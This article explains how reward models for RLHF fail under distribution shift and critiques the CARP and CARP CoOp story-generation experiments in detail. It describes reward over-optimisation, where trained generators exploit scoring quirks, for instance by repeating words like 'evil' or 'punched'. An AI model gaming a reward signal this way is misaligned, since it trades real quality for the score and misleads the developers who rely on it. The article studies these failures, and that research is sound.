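# How well learned reward models hold up under distribution shift, and what prompt tuning changes

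## Reward models, distribution shift and learned prompts

A reward model is a trained network that scores text as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use its scores to train or steer a text generator, which the research literature calls the policy. The wider procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

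Reward models are vulnerable to distribution shift, which is any difference between the texts a model learned from and the texts it must score. Some of the texts it must score exist only because they score well. Under such a shift, a high score may no longer indicate that a person would like the answer.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can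 change. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and training uses only that preference, not how much better the answer was.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the person chose, $y_l$ the answer the person rejected, and $r(x,y)$ the score. The predicted probability of the person's choice is

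$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss, which training tries to make small on average over all pairs, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The gap is 1.0 and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. If the person did prefer it, the loss is about 0.31. If the person chose the other answer, to which the model gave only a 27% chance, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and then past each other. A pair that the network already ranks correctly with a gap of 5 has a loss below 0.01 and barely changes the network.

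The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so the data also do not show whether a recipe scored 3 is better than a poem scored 2. The formula also assumes that all annotators judge by one shared hidden scale. In practice they differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu, Shi and Sun warn that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted scores.

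### Three forms of reward model

The standard reward model is a trained language model with a small added linear layer, or "head", that outputs a single number. The network processes the prompt and the answer together. By the last token (a token is a word or part of a word), it has computed a long vector that represents the whole text, and the head takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Lambert notes that developers commonly train such a model for a single pass through the data because more passes risk overfitting.

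A rarer form of reward model uses a pair of encoders, networks that each turn a text into a vector. *Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced CARP, a model for judging stories that has one encoder for story passages and another for critiques. Its score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. CARP's training is contrastive: it moves the vectors of a passage and its own critique closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart, so nobody has to rank stories against each other. To use CARP as a reward model, a person writes the critique that a good story should earn, and CARP scores each new story by its similarity to that critique. *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022) used this method to train a story generator.

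A generative reward model, or LLM judge, writes its verdict as text. The developer prompts a language model with instructions, the user's question and one or more answers, and a program extracts a grade or a winner from the reply. Many prompts also include a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, say that rubrics make the standard explicit and easier to audit, but that a rubric which misses an important requirement can yield a misleading reward even when the written feedback is fluent. Judges are also slower than a scalar head because they have to write text before there is a score.

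Sources differ on whether generative or scalar reward models are more accurate. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues find that in some reasoning tasks generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same language model. These findings can both be true, because writing out the steps helps in checking a proof but less obviously helps in judging the tone of a reply.

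### Three ways in which scores shape text

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the top score. The policy's weights do not change. A larger $n$ gives a better chance of finding a strong answer, but if the reward model is flawed, it also gives a better chance of finding an answer that the model wrongly scores highly.

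Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

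where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. In practice a program estimates it from the policy's own answers, by comparing how probable each model finds the same tokens.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilting of the starting model. A difference of $\Delta r$ between two scores therefore multiplies the odds between the two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\tau}$. For the earlier scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the odds change by a factor of 2.7 when $\tau = 1$ and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\tau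 = 0.1$. If the one-point gap was an error, the error changes the odds by the same factor.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the same solution, in which the best policy is a tilted version of the starting model, and solves it for the score. The score equals $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the scores of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, so developers can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Plain DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often generated by other models. Online DPO uses a reward model again. The current policy generates new answers, the reward model labels the better one in each pair, the policy trains on those pairs, and the cycle repeats. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) study a loop of this kind in *On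 the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, labelling pairs with either a separately trained reward model or the scores that a DPO policy implies.

These methods depend on different features of a score. Best-of-n needs the highest-scoring answer to be the right one, and online DPO, in this basic version, needs the right winner in each pair. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because it depends on the size of every gap between scores.

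### Four kinds of shift

Prompt shift is a change in the requests, such as when a reward model that learned from questions about cooking has to score answers about tax returns. Lin and colleagues create a milder shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles.

Response shift is a change in the answers while the requests stay the same. For example, people still ask how to boil an egg, but a newer chatbot replies with headings and bullet points where the old one wrote two sentences. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, were early in separating response shift from prompt shift. They translated the prompts, the responses or both out of English to measure each effect alone.

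In preference shift, the standard by which people judge texts changes, even if the texts stay the same. For example, last year's annotators might have found it friendly for a shop's chatbot to greet customers by first name, while this year's guidelines call it intrusive. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, list changing guidelines and user expectations among the reasons why a judge that agreed with people at launch can later disagree with them. The annotators themselves may also change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in raters' judgements alters the recorded preferences, then the fitted gaps between scores, and then the policy's odds of producing one answer over another. A test set that the same raters labelled in the same period would share the bias and so would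 not reveal it.

Policy-induced shift is response shift that the training itself causes. For example, a reward model may learn a mild link between length and preference because longer answers in its data were usually more thorough. A policy trained on its scores then starts to write longer answers, and may eventually answer a question about a library's opening hours with three pages. No annotator saw a three-page answer to such a question, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training texts and on the optimised policy's texts.

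Policy-induced shift differs from other distribution shift because the reward model's errors no longer fall at random. Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers of equal quality, and its scores are right on average but carry random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors cancel out over the whole set, but the top-scoring answer will on average score about 2.5 points above its true quality. Best-of-n makes this selection once per prompt. Reinforcement learning makes it repeatedly, and each round moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

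### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers call a reward model robust in two senses, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A reward model is robust in one sense if it ranks unfamiliar text correctly. The usual measure is static accuracy on texts that differ from the training data, which is the share of pairs in a fixed test set that the model ranks as the labels do. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a strict version of the corresponding failure, in which the model's ranking flips after a rewording that preserves both the content of the two answers and which one people would prefer. For example, replacing "the shop closes at six" with "closing time is 6 p.m." should not change which answer wins.

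In the other sense, a robust reward model gives a signal that the policy cannot exploit. The test is downstream quality, meaning the quality of the text the policy produces after training or selection with the scores. Castricato and colleagues mostly mean robustness in this sense. Their generator sometimes exploited CARP's score and collapsed, and at other times learned nothing, so they set out to build a reward that would train a generator reliably. Their case also shows that resistance to exploitation is not enough, because a score that hardly varies is hard to exploit but also gives the generator little to learn from.

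A reward model that is accurate on a static test set may not hold up when a policy is trained against it, and the reverse is also possible. Static accuracy gives every test pair the same weight, whereas training pushes the policy towards the texts with the highest scores. A reward model that ranks 95 pairs in 100 correctly may make its five errors in just the style towards which the policy is moving. Another that ranks only 75 correctly may go wrong only on near-ties, where picking the worse answer does little harm. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes the same distinction when it reviews ensembles, which combine several reward models, and weight averaging, which merges them into one: both help under distribution shift, but neither fully removes the blind spots that a policy can exploit. Liu, Xu and colleagues also warn that accuracy in telling good answers from bad may not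 track performance in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. A claim that a method makes reward models "more robust" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which test was used.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. LeVine and colleagues define the confidence for a pair as the larger of the two Bradley–Terry probabilities, so scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give a confidence of 0.73. A calibrated model ranks 73% of the pairs with that confidence correctly. They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the test pairs into ten bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. If half the pairs have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have 0.6 for both, the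 error is 0.05.

Calibration and accuracy can vary independently. Multiplying every score by three leaves every ranking and best-of-n choice unchanged, but it raises the confidence on the example pair from 0.73 to 0.95. In reinforcement learning, the same multiplication effectively cuts the KL penalty to a third of its strength, so an overconfident reward model moves the policy further from its starting point than the preference data justifies.

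### Soft prompts

One can change how a reward model scores without retraining it. With a generative reward model, the obvious way is to rewrite its instructions. A language model converts each token of those instructions into a vector from a fixed table, then works with the vectors. A soft prompt replaces the words with a short sequence of vectors that are trained directly and need not match any entry in the table.

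Janusko and colleagues place theirs in front of the input. If the ordinary text becomes the vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, the network receives

$$(p_1, \ldots, p_m, e_1, \ldots, e_n)$$

where $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ are the learned vectors. Prompt tuning means training these alone. The judge predicts a grade for a chatbot's reply, the loss compares the prediction with the rounded average of the human grades, and the correction travels back through the network to the $p$ vectors while all other weights stay frozen. The vectors still affect how the model processes the text, since its attention mechanism lets later tokens draw on them as they would on written context. The technique also works with encoders: Castricato and colleagues learned vectors of this kind to stand in for the critique that a user of CARP would otherwise have to write.

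A soft prompt of $m$ vectors, each of width $d$, has $m \times d$ trainable numbers. Janusko and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 vectors and chose 32. One of the models they adapted is Llama 3.1 8B, whose width is 4,096 according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its soft prompt therefore has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trained numbers, about one for every 61,000 of the model's roughly 8 billion frozen ones. At two bytes per number, the soft prompt takes up about a quarter of a megabyte and the model about 16 gigabytes. A company could keep a separate soft prompt for each set of guidelines, and train a new one when the guidelines change, without altering the model.

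Soft prompts are harder to audit than written rubrics. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) found that soft prompts learned for a language model that solves mathematics problems cannot be read as words. An auditor can notice a missing criterion by reading a rubric, but has to infer a soft prompt's criteria from the scores it produces.

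## An experiment judged by human readers: prompt tuning a reward model for stories

The CARP project is an early and fairly direct test of whether a learned prompt makes a reward model better to train against. Matiana and colleagues built CARP in 2021 at EleutherAI, an open research collective, to judge stories. A year later Castricato and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first paper, trained a story generator on CARP's scores and ran into trouble. They then added a soft prompt and a fixed set of labels to CARP, trained the generator again, and asked human readers whether its stories fitted the request better. They called the altered reward model CARP CoOp. (The method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also goes by the name CARP but has nothing to do with this work.)

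### How CARP learned to match stories with critiques

Matiana and colleagues wanted a way to judge stories that was cheap enough to use during training. Human readers cost too much, and older automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words a text shares with a reference text, are easy to game.

The training data came from unpublished stories that other people had commented on. The Story-Critique dataset holds more than 80,000 stories and 1,378,696 critiques. Each critique refers to one passage, and the two form a matching pair. An automatic sentiment classifier labeled about two thirds of the critiques negative, and these were on average twice as long as the positive ones.

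If a critique in the raw pairs quotes its passage, a network can match the two by their shared words without learning anything about criticism. Matiana and colleagues therefore replaced any shared run of four or more words with a marker. They also replaced proper names with generic ones such as "John0", partly to protect the writers and partly because a network could match a pair by a shared name too.

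Both of CARP's encoders started as copies of RoBERTa, an existing language model that reads text but does not write it. Each turns its input into a vector of 2,048 numbers with length 1. The loss is the one that OpenAI used for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) writes it out in full. Let $s_i$ be the vector of the $i$-th story passage in a batch of $N$ pairs, $c_i$ the vector of its critique, and $t$ a "temperature" that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. For vectors of length 1, the product $s_i \cdot c_j$ is the cosine similarity. The two halves of the loss for pair $i$ are

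$$\mathcal{L}_i^{s \to c} = -\log \frac{e^{s_i \cdot c_i / t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_i \cdot c_j / t}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_i^{c \to s} = -\log \frac{e^{s_i \cdot c_i / t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j \cdot c_i / t}}$$

The first half of the loss is small when the model matches a passage to its own critique among all the critiques in the batch. The second half is small when the model matches a critique to its own passage. The full loss averages both halves over all the pairs, so people call it symmetric.

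A batch of three invented pairs shows the arithmetic. One passage describes a duel, one a lost dog, and one a harbour at dawn. Suppose the encoders currently give these cosine similarities:

| | Critique of the duel | Critique of the lost dog | Critique of the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duel passage** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Lost-dog passage** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Harbour passage** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

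With $t = 0.2$, the first row becomes 3, 1 and 2. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the model matches the duel passage to its own critique with probability 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. The lost-dog passage has the same probability and loss. The harbour passage is closer to the duel's critique than to its own, so its probability of a correct match is only 0.24 and its loss is 1.41. The average loss over the rows is 0.74. The same calculation down the columns gives probabilities of 0.59, 0.74 and 0.27 and an average loss of 0.71, so the loss for the batch is about 0.72. Guessing at random among the three would give a loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10.

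Training then adjusts each similarity in proportion to how far its probability is from the right answer. In the harbour row, the duel's critique has a probability of 0.67 and the lost dog's has 0.09, when both should be 0. Training therefore pushes the passage away from the duel's critique about seven times as strongly as from the lost dog's. The network learns most from the mismatches that look most like matches, and a larger batch contains more of them. CARP's real batches had 2,048 pairs, so the network had to distinguish each passage's own critique from 2,047 wrong ones.

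The loss counts some reasonable matches as errors. A comment such as "you can cut this" suits thousands of passages, but each copy of it counts as correct only for the passage it came with. This may partly explain why CARP's accuracy at matching comments to passages looks low. After 1,400 training steps, or about two passes through the data, the largest of three versions (715 million parameters) found the right match 17.6% of the time on 1,000 held-out pairs. The smallest (58 million parameters) did so 14.2% of the time. If the choice was among all 1,000, guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the encoders had learned a good deal. But they had learned it from passages by human writers and the comments those passages happened to receive.

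### The test against 200 readers

Matiana et al. tested whether CARP's similarities agree with readers' judgements. They used seven stories by colleagues who did not know the model, and wrote nine candidate reviews, such as "This kind of drags on" and "Could use more visual imagery". They then recruited 200 people and asked each to read three of the stories and choose the reviews that fitted, which gave about 86 readers per story. Readers chose 3.2 reviews on average, and their votes gave each story a distribution over the nine reviews. The researchers compared this with the distribution CARP produced from its similarities.

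The baselines were three versions of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Two used written instructions alone, and the third was trained on the Story-Critique data to write critiques. Each was judged by the probability it assigned to each review given the story. CARP came closer to the readers than all three, even though the largest CARP was about an eighth of GPT-J's size. CARP also improved with scale, and the cosine similarity between the largest model's distribution and the readers' reached 0.9 on some stories. The GPT-J trained on the same critiques did worst, so the data alone did not explain CARP's advantage, and the contrastive objective seems to have mattered.

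The 0.9 figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gave all nine reviews equal weight would already get at least 0.33, and more if the readers disagreed among themselves. Seven stories is also a very small sample. People had written those stories without CARP in mind, so the test could not show how CARP would perform once a generator was optimized for CARP's scores.

CARP is also sensitive to how the user words a critique. Matiana and colleagues found that a smiley face could be used to detect passages with no serious problems, because the commenters often added one when they liked something. The marker for a removed quotation could be used to detect grammatical faults, because comments about wording tend to open with a quotation. For ordinary critiques, they had a second model paraphrase each one four ways and averaged the scores. Without a learned prompt, a user who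 wants "a sad story" has to guess which phrase CARP associates with sadness.

### From judge to reward, and two ways to fail

Castricato and colleagues further trained GPT-2-750M, a small language model from 2019, on ROCStories, a collection of 100,000 five-sentence stories about everyday events. The resulting model wrote short, plain stories but did not tailor them to what a user wanted.

They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning with PPO. In each round, the generator received the first five tokens of a held-out story and wrote a continuation of up to 60 tokens. The reward combined CARP's score for the finished text with the usual drift penalty at every token. They froze all but the last two layers of the generator. A run of 20,000 steps took about an hour on one A100, a data-centre chip, so training a separate generator for each request took little compute.

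The penalty allowed the generator to move far from the original model. Castricato and colleagues list a target KL divergence of 50 for one of their runs. If that figure is the total over a whole story, as is usual, a typical story from the trained generator would be around $e^{50}$ times as probable under that generator as under the original model. A generator that can move this far can produce text very different from any on which the reward model has been checked.

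Castricato and colleagues attribute both failures, the generators that collapsed and the ones that learned nothing, to how CARP's scores were distributed. CARP gave most stories a middling similarity to most critiques, so PPO had little basis for favoring better continuations over worse ones. When CARP did respond strongly to a criterion, the generator overfitted to whatever triggered the response.

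The sample stories in their appendix illustrate this. Plain CARP trained one generator to write about morally good characters, and five of its ten printed stories include a homeless person or a homeless shelter. Kindness to a beggar is a fair example of goodness, but half the stories is a lot. The generator for evil characters did something cruder, using the word "evil" in three of its five printed stories, one of which begins "This story was about an evil clown." Naming the quality is an easy way to move a story's vector towards a critique that names it too. The samples are small and the researchers may have selected them, but they show both generators drifting, though neither had collapsed completely.

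PPO itself may also explain at least some of the failed runs. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, a 2024 conversation with Nathan Lambert, Castricato recalled trying PPO for work with critiques in 2021 and said that it "was not ready whatsoever". TRL, the software library available for the job, was abandoned and full of bugs at the time. He and Alex Havrilla, the joint first author of the CARP CoOp paper, made their own copy of it and eventually rewrote it as trlX. He also said that good results with PPO depend on starting many runs and stopping the bad ones early. So if the generator learned nothing in a run, the reward might have been flat, but it might also have been one of PPO's many bad runs. Castricato and colleagues do not report how often runs failed with each reward model, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

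### The repair, step by step

The repair replaces an open-ended question, "how similar is this story to this critique?", with a choice among a few labels.

Castricato and colleagues first looked for groups among the critiques. They used UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together, to reduce the 2,048-dimensional vectors from CARP's critique encoder to two dimensions. They chose two dimensions because that left the fewest critiques without a group. They then ran HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and treats scattered points as noise, and found 91 clusters. About half of the critiques didn't belong to any cluster.

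The researchers read several critiques from each cluster and wrote a caption for it. They threw out clusters with no clear theme and merged those that shared one, such as two neighbouring clusters about humour. Some captions describe craft, such as "abrupt transition" and "info-dump", while others describe subject matter, such as "horses" and "trains and tracks". For each cluster they kept, they averaged its members' vectors in the original 2,048 dimensions and rescaled the average to length 1 to get a centre point for the theme.

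For the main model, the researchers chose six themes that lay far apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They then gave each story passage the label whose centre was closest to its critique's vector, and discarded pairs in which the critique was not clearly close to any centre (the cut-off was twice the average similarity in the dataset). No person assigned these pseudo-labels one by one, but they contain some human judgement because each depends on what a reader chose to comment on.

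They took 1,000 of the labelled passages for each theme, or 6,000 in all. When some themes had many more examples than others, the new model overfitted to the common ones and gave only a weak signal for the rest.

The learned prompt comes in at this point, in place of a written critique. Its design comes from CoOp, a method for CLIP that Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduced to save people from hunting for the right words. (Adding the single word "a" before the name of the object had raised CLIP's accuracy on one set of images by more than five percentage points.) For label $k$, CARP CoOp's critique encoder receives

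$$(v_1, \ldots, v_{M/2},\; u_k,\; v_{M/2+1}, \ldots, v_M)$$

All the labels share the vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_M$, and only $u_k$ differs. The shared vectors can learn what a useful critique looks like in general, while $u_k$ learns what is specific to a label such as fighting or music. In Zhou and colleagues' image version, $u_k$ is the ordinary vector for a word such as "cat". Castricato and colleagues instead learn $u_k$, so the label's name does not affect the result.

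The encoder turns each of the six soft prompts into a vector $g_k$. The model compares all six with the story's vector $s$ and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s \cdot g_k / t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{s \cdot g_j / t}}$$

The target is a distribution $q$ over the same six labels, computed from how close the critique lay to each centre. Training makes the KL divergence between the two small, which in its usual form is

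$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{6} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Castricato and colleagues preferred a distribution over labels to a single right answer because many stories fit more than one label, such as a story about a family that has an accident. Their appendix describes a simpler loss, $-\log p_k$ for the assigned label, which equals the loss computed with $q$ when $q$ puts all its weight on that label.

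During training, the generator's reward comes from the log-probability of the requested label. Suppose two stories are written for the label "fighting". A boxing match has a similarity of 0.30 to "fighting" and 0.20 to each of the other five labels, while a bland story has a similarity of 0.30 to all six. Plain CARP would score both stories 0.30. With $t = 0.05$, the new reward model gives "fighting" a probability of 0.60 for the boxing match and 0.17 for the bland story. The log-probabilities are −0.52 and −1.79, and PPO can use that difference to train the generator.

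The formula also limits what the generator can gain by going to extremes. The log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a story that already has a probability of 0.99 can gain only about 0.01 more reward. The reward rises steeply while a story is ambiguous and is almost flat once its label is obvious. In theory, the formula therefore addresses both failures.

A second model, for moral alignment, needed different data because the critiques rarely discuss whether a character is good or bad. Castricato and colleagues took an existing collection of 12,000 short narratives about moral and immoral acts, then had GPT-J write similar stories and classify each main character as good, neutral or evil. This gave 17,157 labelled stories. Again, 1,000 stories per label were enough for training.

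### What the readers recognised

The human study compared four ways to get a story with a requested property. The first was GeDi, in which a second model adjusts the probability of each next word to steer GPT-2 towards a topic. The second was GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model more than 20 times as large as GPT-2-750M, with the request included in its written prompt. The other two were GPT-2-750M trained with plain CARP and GPT-2-750M trained with CARP CoOp. Each method was used for nine requests (six topics and three moral alignments), which made 36 generators, and each generator produced 20 story segments.

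Castricato and colleagues recruited 25 people through Prolific, a site that finds participants for research. Each person read 44 segments in random order and chose the label that best described each one from a list. They did not know which label the generator had been asked to follow. The figures below are the shares of segments for which they chose that label.

| | Topics | Character alignment |
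|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 0.371 | 0.561 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.489 | 0.460 |
| CARP | 0.533 | 0.506 |
| CARP CoOp | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| *Random guessing* | *0.167* | *0.333* |

All four methods did better than guessing, and CARP CoOp did best in both columns. The chance level for topics assumes that readers chose from six. According to a caption in the paper, there were no CARP CoOp generators for romance and horror, which suggests that the other methods may have written on those topics too. If readers chose from eight topics, the chance level was 0.125. It is also unclear from the paper whether the other methods' averages include romance and horror, which would affect the comparison.

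Castricato and colleagues give no margin of error for these differences. A rough one follows from the design. The readers made 25 × 44 = 1,100 judgements. If these were spread evenly over the 36 generators, each method received about 183 judgements on topics and 92 on alignment. For two shares $a$ and $b$ with $n$ independent judgements each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a) + b(1-b)}{n}}$$

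On topics, CARP CoOp leads plain CARP by 0.082 with a standard error of 0.051, or about 1.6 standard errors. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in nine. On alignment, the lead is 0.169, or about 2.4 standard errors, which would occur by chance about one time in 50. CARP CoOp's lead over GPT-NeoX-20B is less likely to be due to chance, at about 2.4 standard errors on topics and 3.0 on alignment. Plain CARP's lead over GPT-NeoX-20B is less than one standard error on both measures.

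Even these estimates are probably too generous. The judgements were not independent, since 25 people made all of them and some segments had several readers. Each trained generator also came from only one training run, as far as the paper shows, so the 183 judgements for CARP CoOp on topics cover six runs, and the 92 on alignment cover three. The researchers themselves report that these runs were unreliable, so a second set might have moved the averages by more than the standard errors suggest.

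Results also varied considerably between labels. CARP CoOp beat GPT-NeoX-20B on every topic except religion. It did at least as well as GPT-NeoX-20B on all three alignment labels, whereas plain CARP beat GPT-NeoX-20B only for good characters. Readers agreed with each other less about imagery (0.58) than about the other labels (around 0.75), which is unsurprising because almost any passage contains some description.

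The larger model in the comparison, GPT-NeoX-20B, is 20 times the size, but it came out in 2022 and had no training in following instructions. When asked for a good character, it once replied with an unfinished sentence about an accidentally deleted file. The comparison shows that a small model trained on a reward can beat a larger one that often ignores the request. Current chat models seldom ignore a request this simple, so the result may not extend to them.

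### How much of the gain belongs to the prompt

The comparison between CARP and CARP CoOp is the most relevant to prompt tuning, but the two models differ in at least four ways, any of which could have produced the gain. Besides its learned soft prompt, CARP CoOp has a fixed list of labels, so a story earns reward only by fitting one label better than the others. It was also trained further on a balanced set of examples that the researchers had filtered for clarity, and it used a different loss.

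The fixed list of labels may well explain the result on its own. The boxing example above needs no learned prompt, because one could write six critiques by hand, score a story against each with the original CARP, and turn the six similarities into probabilities. Comparing the story's vector with the six cluster centres would be simpler still. Castricato and colleagues point out that this can classify a story with no training beyond the clustering. A generator trained on either of these rewards would have been a good control, but the study has none. If such a generator had matched CARP CoOp, the labels would explain the result.

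It is also unclear whether CARP CoOp is prompt tuning in the strict sense. Zhou and colleagues freeze all of CLIP's weights and train only the prompt vectors. Castricato and colleagues write that they started from the original CARP "with embedding layers frozen". Embedding layers, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, are a small part of an encoder. If the rest of the two encoders was left trainable, the developers fine-tuned the reward model as well as adding a soft prompt. In that case, we could learn little from its results about prompt tuning with the reward model's own weights frozen, which is supposed to be one of the method's attractions.

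CARP CoOp's advantage over plain CARP is largest in the alignment column, but the comparison there is also uneven. CARP CoOp's reward model had trained on 3,000 stories labelled for moral character, while plain CARP had only its critiques, which rarely discuss moral character. GeDi is a fairer comparison because it also trained on the alignment data. It scored 0.561, ahead of both plain CARP and GPT-NeoX-20B, and CARP CoOp leads it by about 1.6 standard errors. Much of the improvement on alignment may come from having labels. The topic comparison is less affected by this, because the pseudo-labels come from data CARP had already trained on, but the lead there is small.

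CARP faced two distribution shifts. It had learned from passages by amateur writers but had to score the output of a small model trained on five-sentence stories. Then, as PPO trained the generator to raise CARP's scores, CARP had to score the resulting text. Both are response shifts, and the second is policy-induced. Castricato and colleagues never measured how accurate either reward model was on such text, though they had most of the data they needed, because the readers had labelled segments from the trained generators. Comparing those labels with the reward models' labels for the same segments would have shown whether CARP CoOp judged this text better than CARP did, or only gave PPO a reward that was easier to optimize. The study measured only one aspect of downstream quality.

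The shift may also have been milder than it sounds. Castricato and colleagues noticed that the trained generators wrote in a more elaborate style than ROCStories, closer to the human stories in CARP's training data, which the generators had never seen. If so, the reward was moving the generators' style towards that of the text CARP was trained on. That would be a useful property in a reward model, but the evidence here is an impression from reading the output.

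Castricato and colleagues say they chose six themes that were well separated in CARP's vectors, and they call their results an upper bound "of sorts". They expect that training on all 91 clusters would rarely do harm, but they report no experiment on it. Five of the six themes are subjects rather than qualities of writing. Distinguishing a story about music from one about religion is much easier than distinguishing a surprising ending from an abrupt one, and the second kind of distinction is closer to what people usually mean by a preference. In their early experiments, the model often confused extreme violence with humour, which hints at what can go wrong outside the chosen six.

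Finally, the readers judged whether they could recognise the request, not whether the story was good. They spent about 25 seconds on each segment, which is enough to spot a topic. The best-scoring method, CARP CoOp, could produce rather strange prose. One of its samples for imagery has a creature that "stretched its tentacles out into fishing web light". The eight printed CARP CoOp stories about fighting all contain the word "punched" or the word "swung", and several contain little else. Plain CARP's stories for the same request are more varied and harder to identify as fights. A reader with a list of six topics would easily identify the punching stories, and the study would record each of them as a success. This kind of test cannot show whether the generator had learned to write about fights or had found the two words that the reward model scored highest. The stories for the evil character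 request were better in this respect. None of the five printed CARP CoOp stories uses the word "evil", and three of them show somebody doing something violent or threatening, although another is about a dog that does not like toast.

Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work. The owners of the Story-Critique data have not made it public. The project's code repository, EleutherAI's *magiCARP*, includes the CoOp step, but its description still lists preference learning as "coming soon".

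## Tests on fixed data: what happens to scores when the input changes

Researchers can measure how well a reward model ranks unfamiliar text without training a generator on its scores. They change the prompts or answers in a fixed test set and see how far static accuracy falls. These tests take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they cover only the changes researchers thought to make.

### Translated and scrambled text

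In 2023, LeVine and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran their translation test on one reward model, built by the OpenAssistant project, and one dataset of human choices between summaries. Each prompt is a text to summarise, and each answer is a summary. The figures for translated text are averages over French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Summary | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
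|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. The calibration errors suggest that the model's confidence hardly changed when the summaries were translated. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the calibration error. By that calculation, its average confidence was about 87% on English text and 86% with translated summaries.

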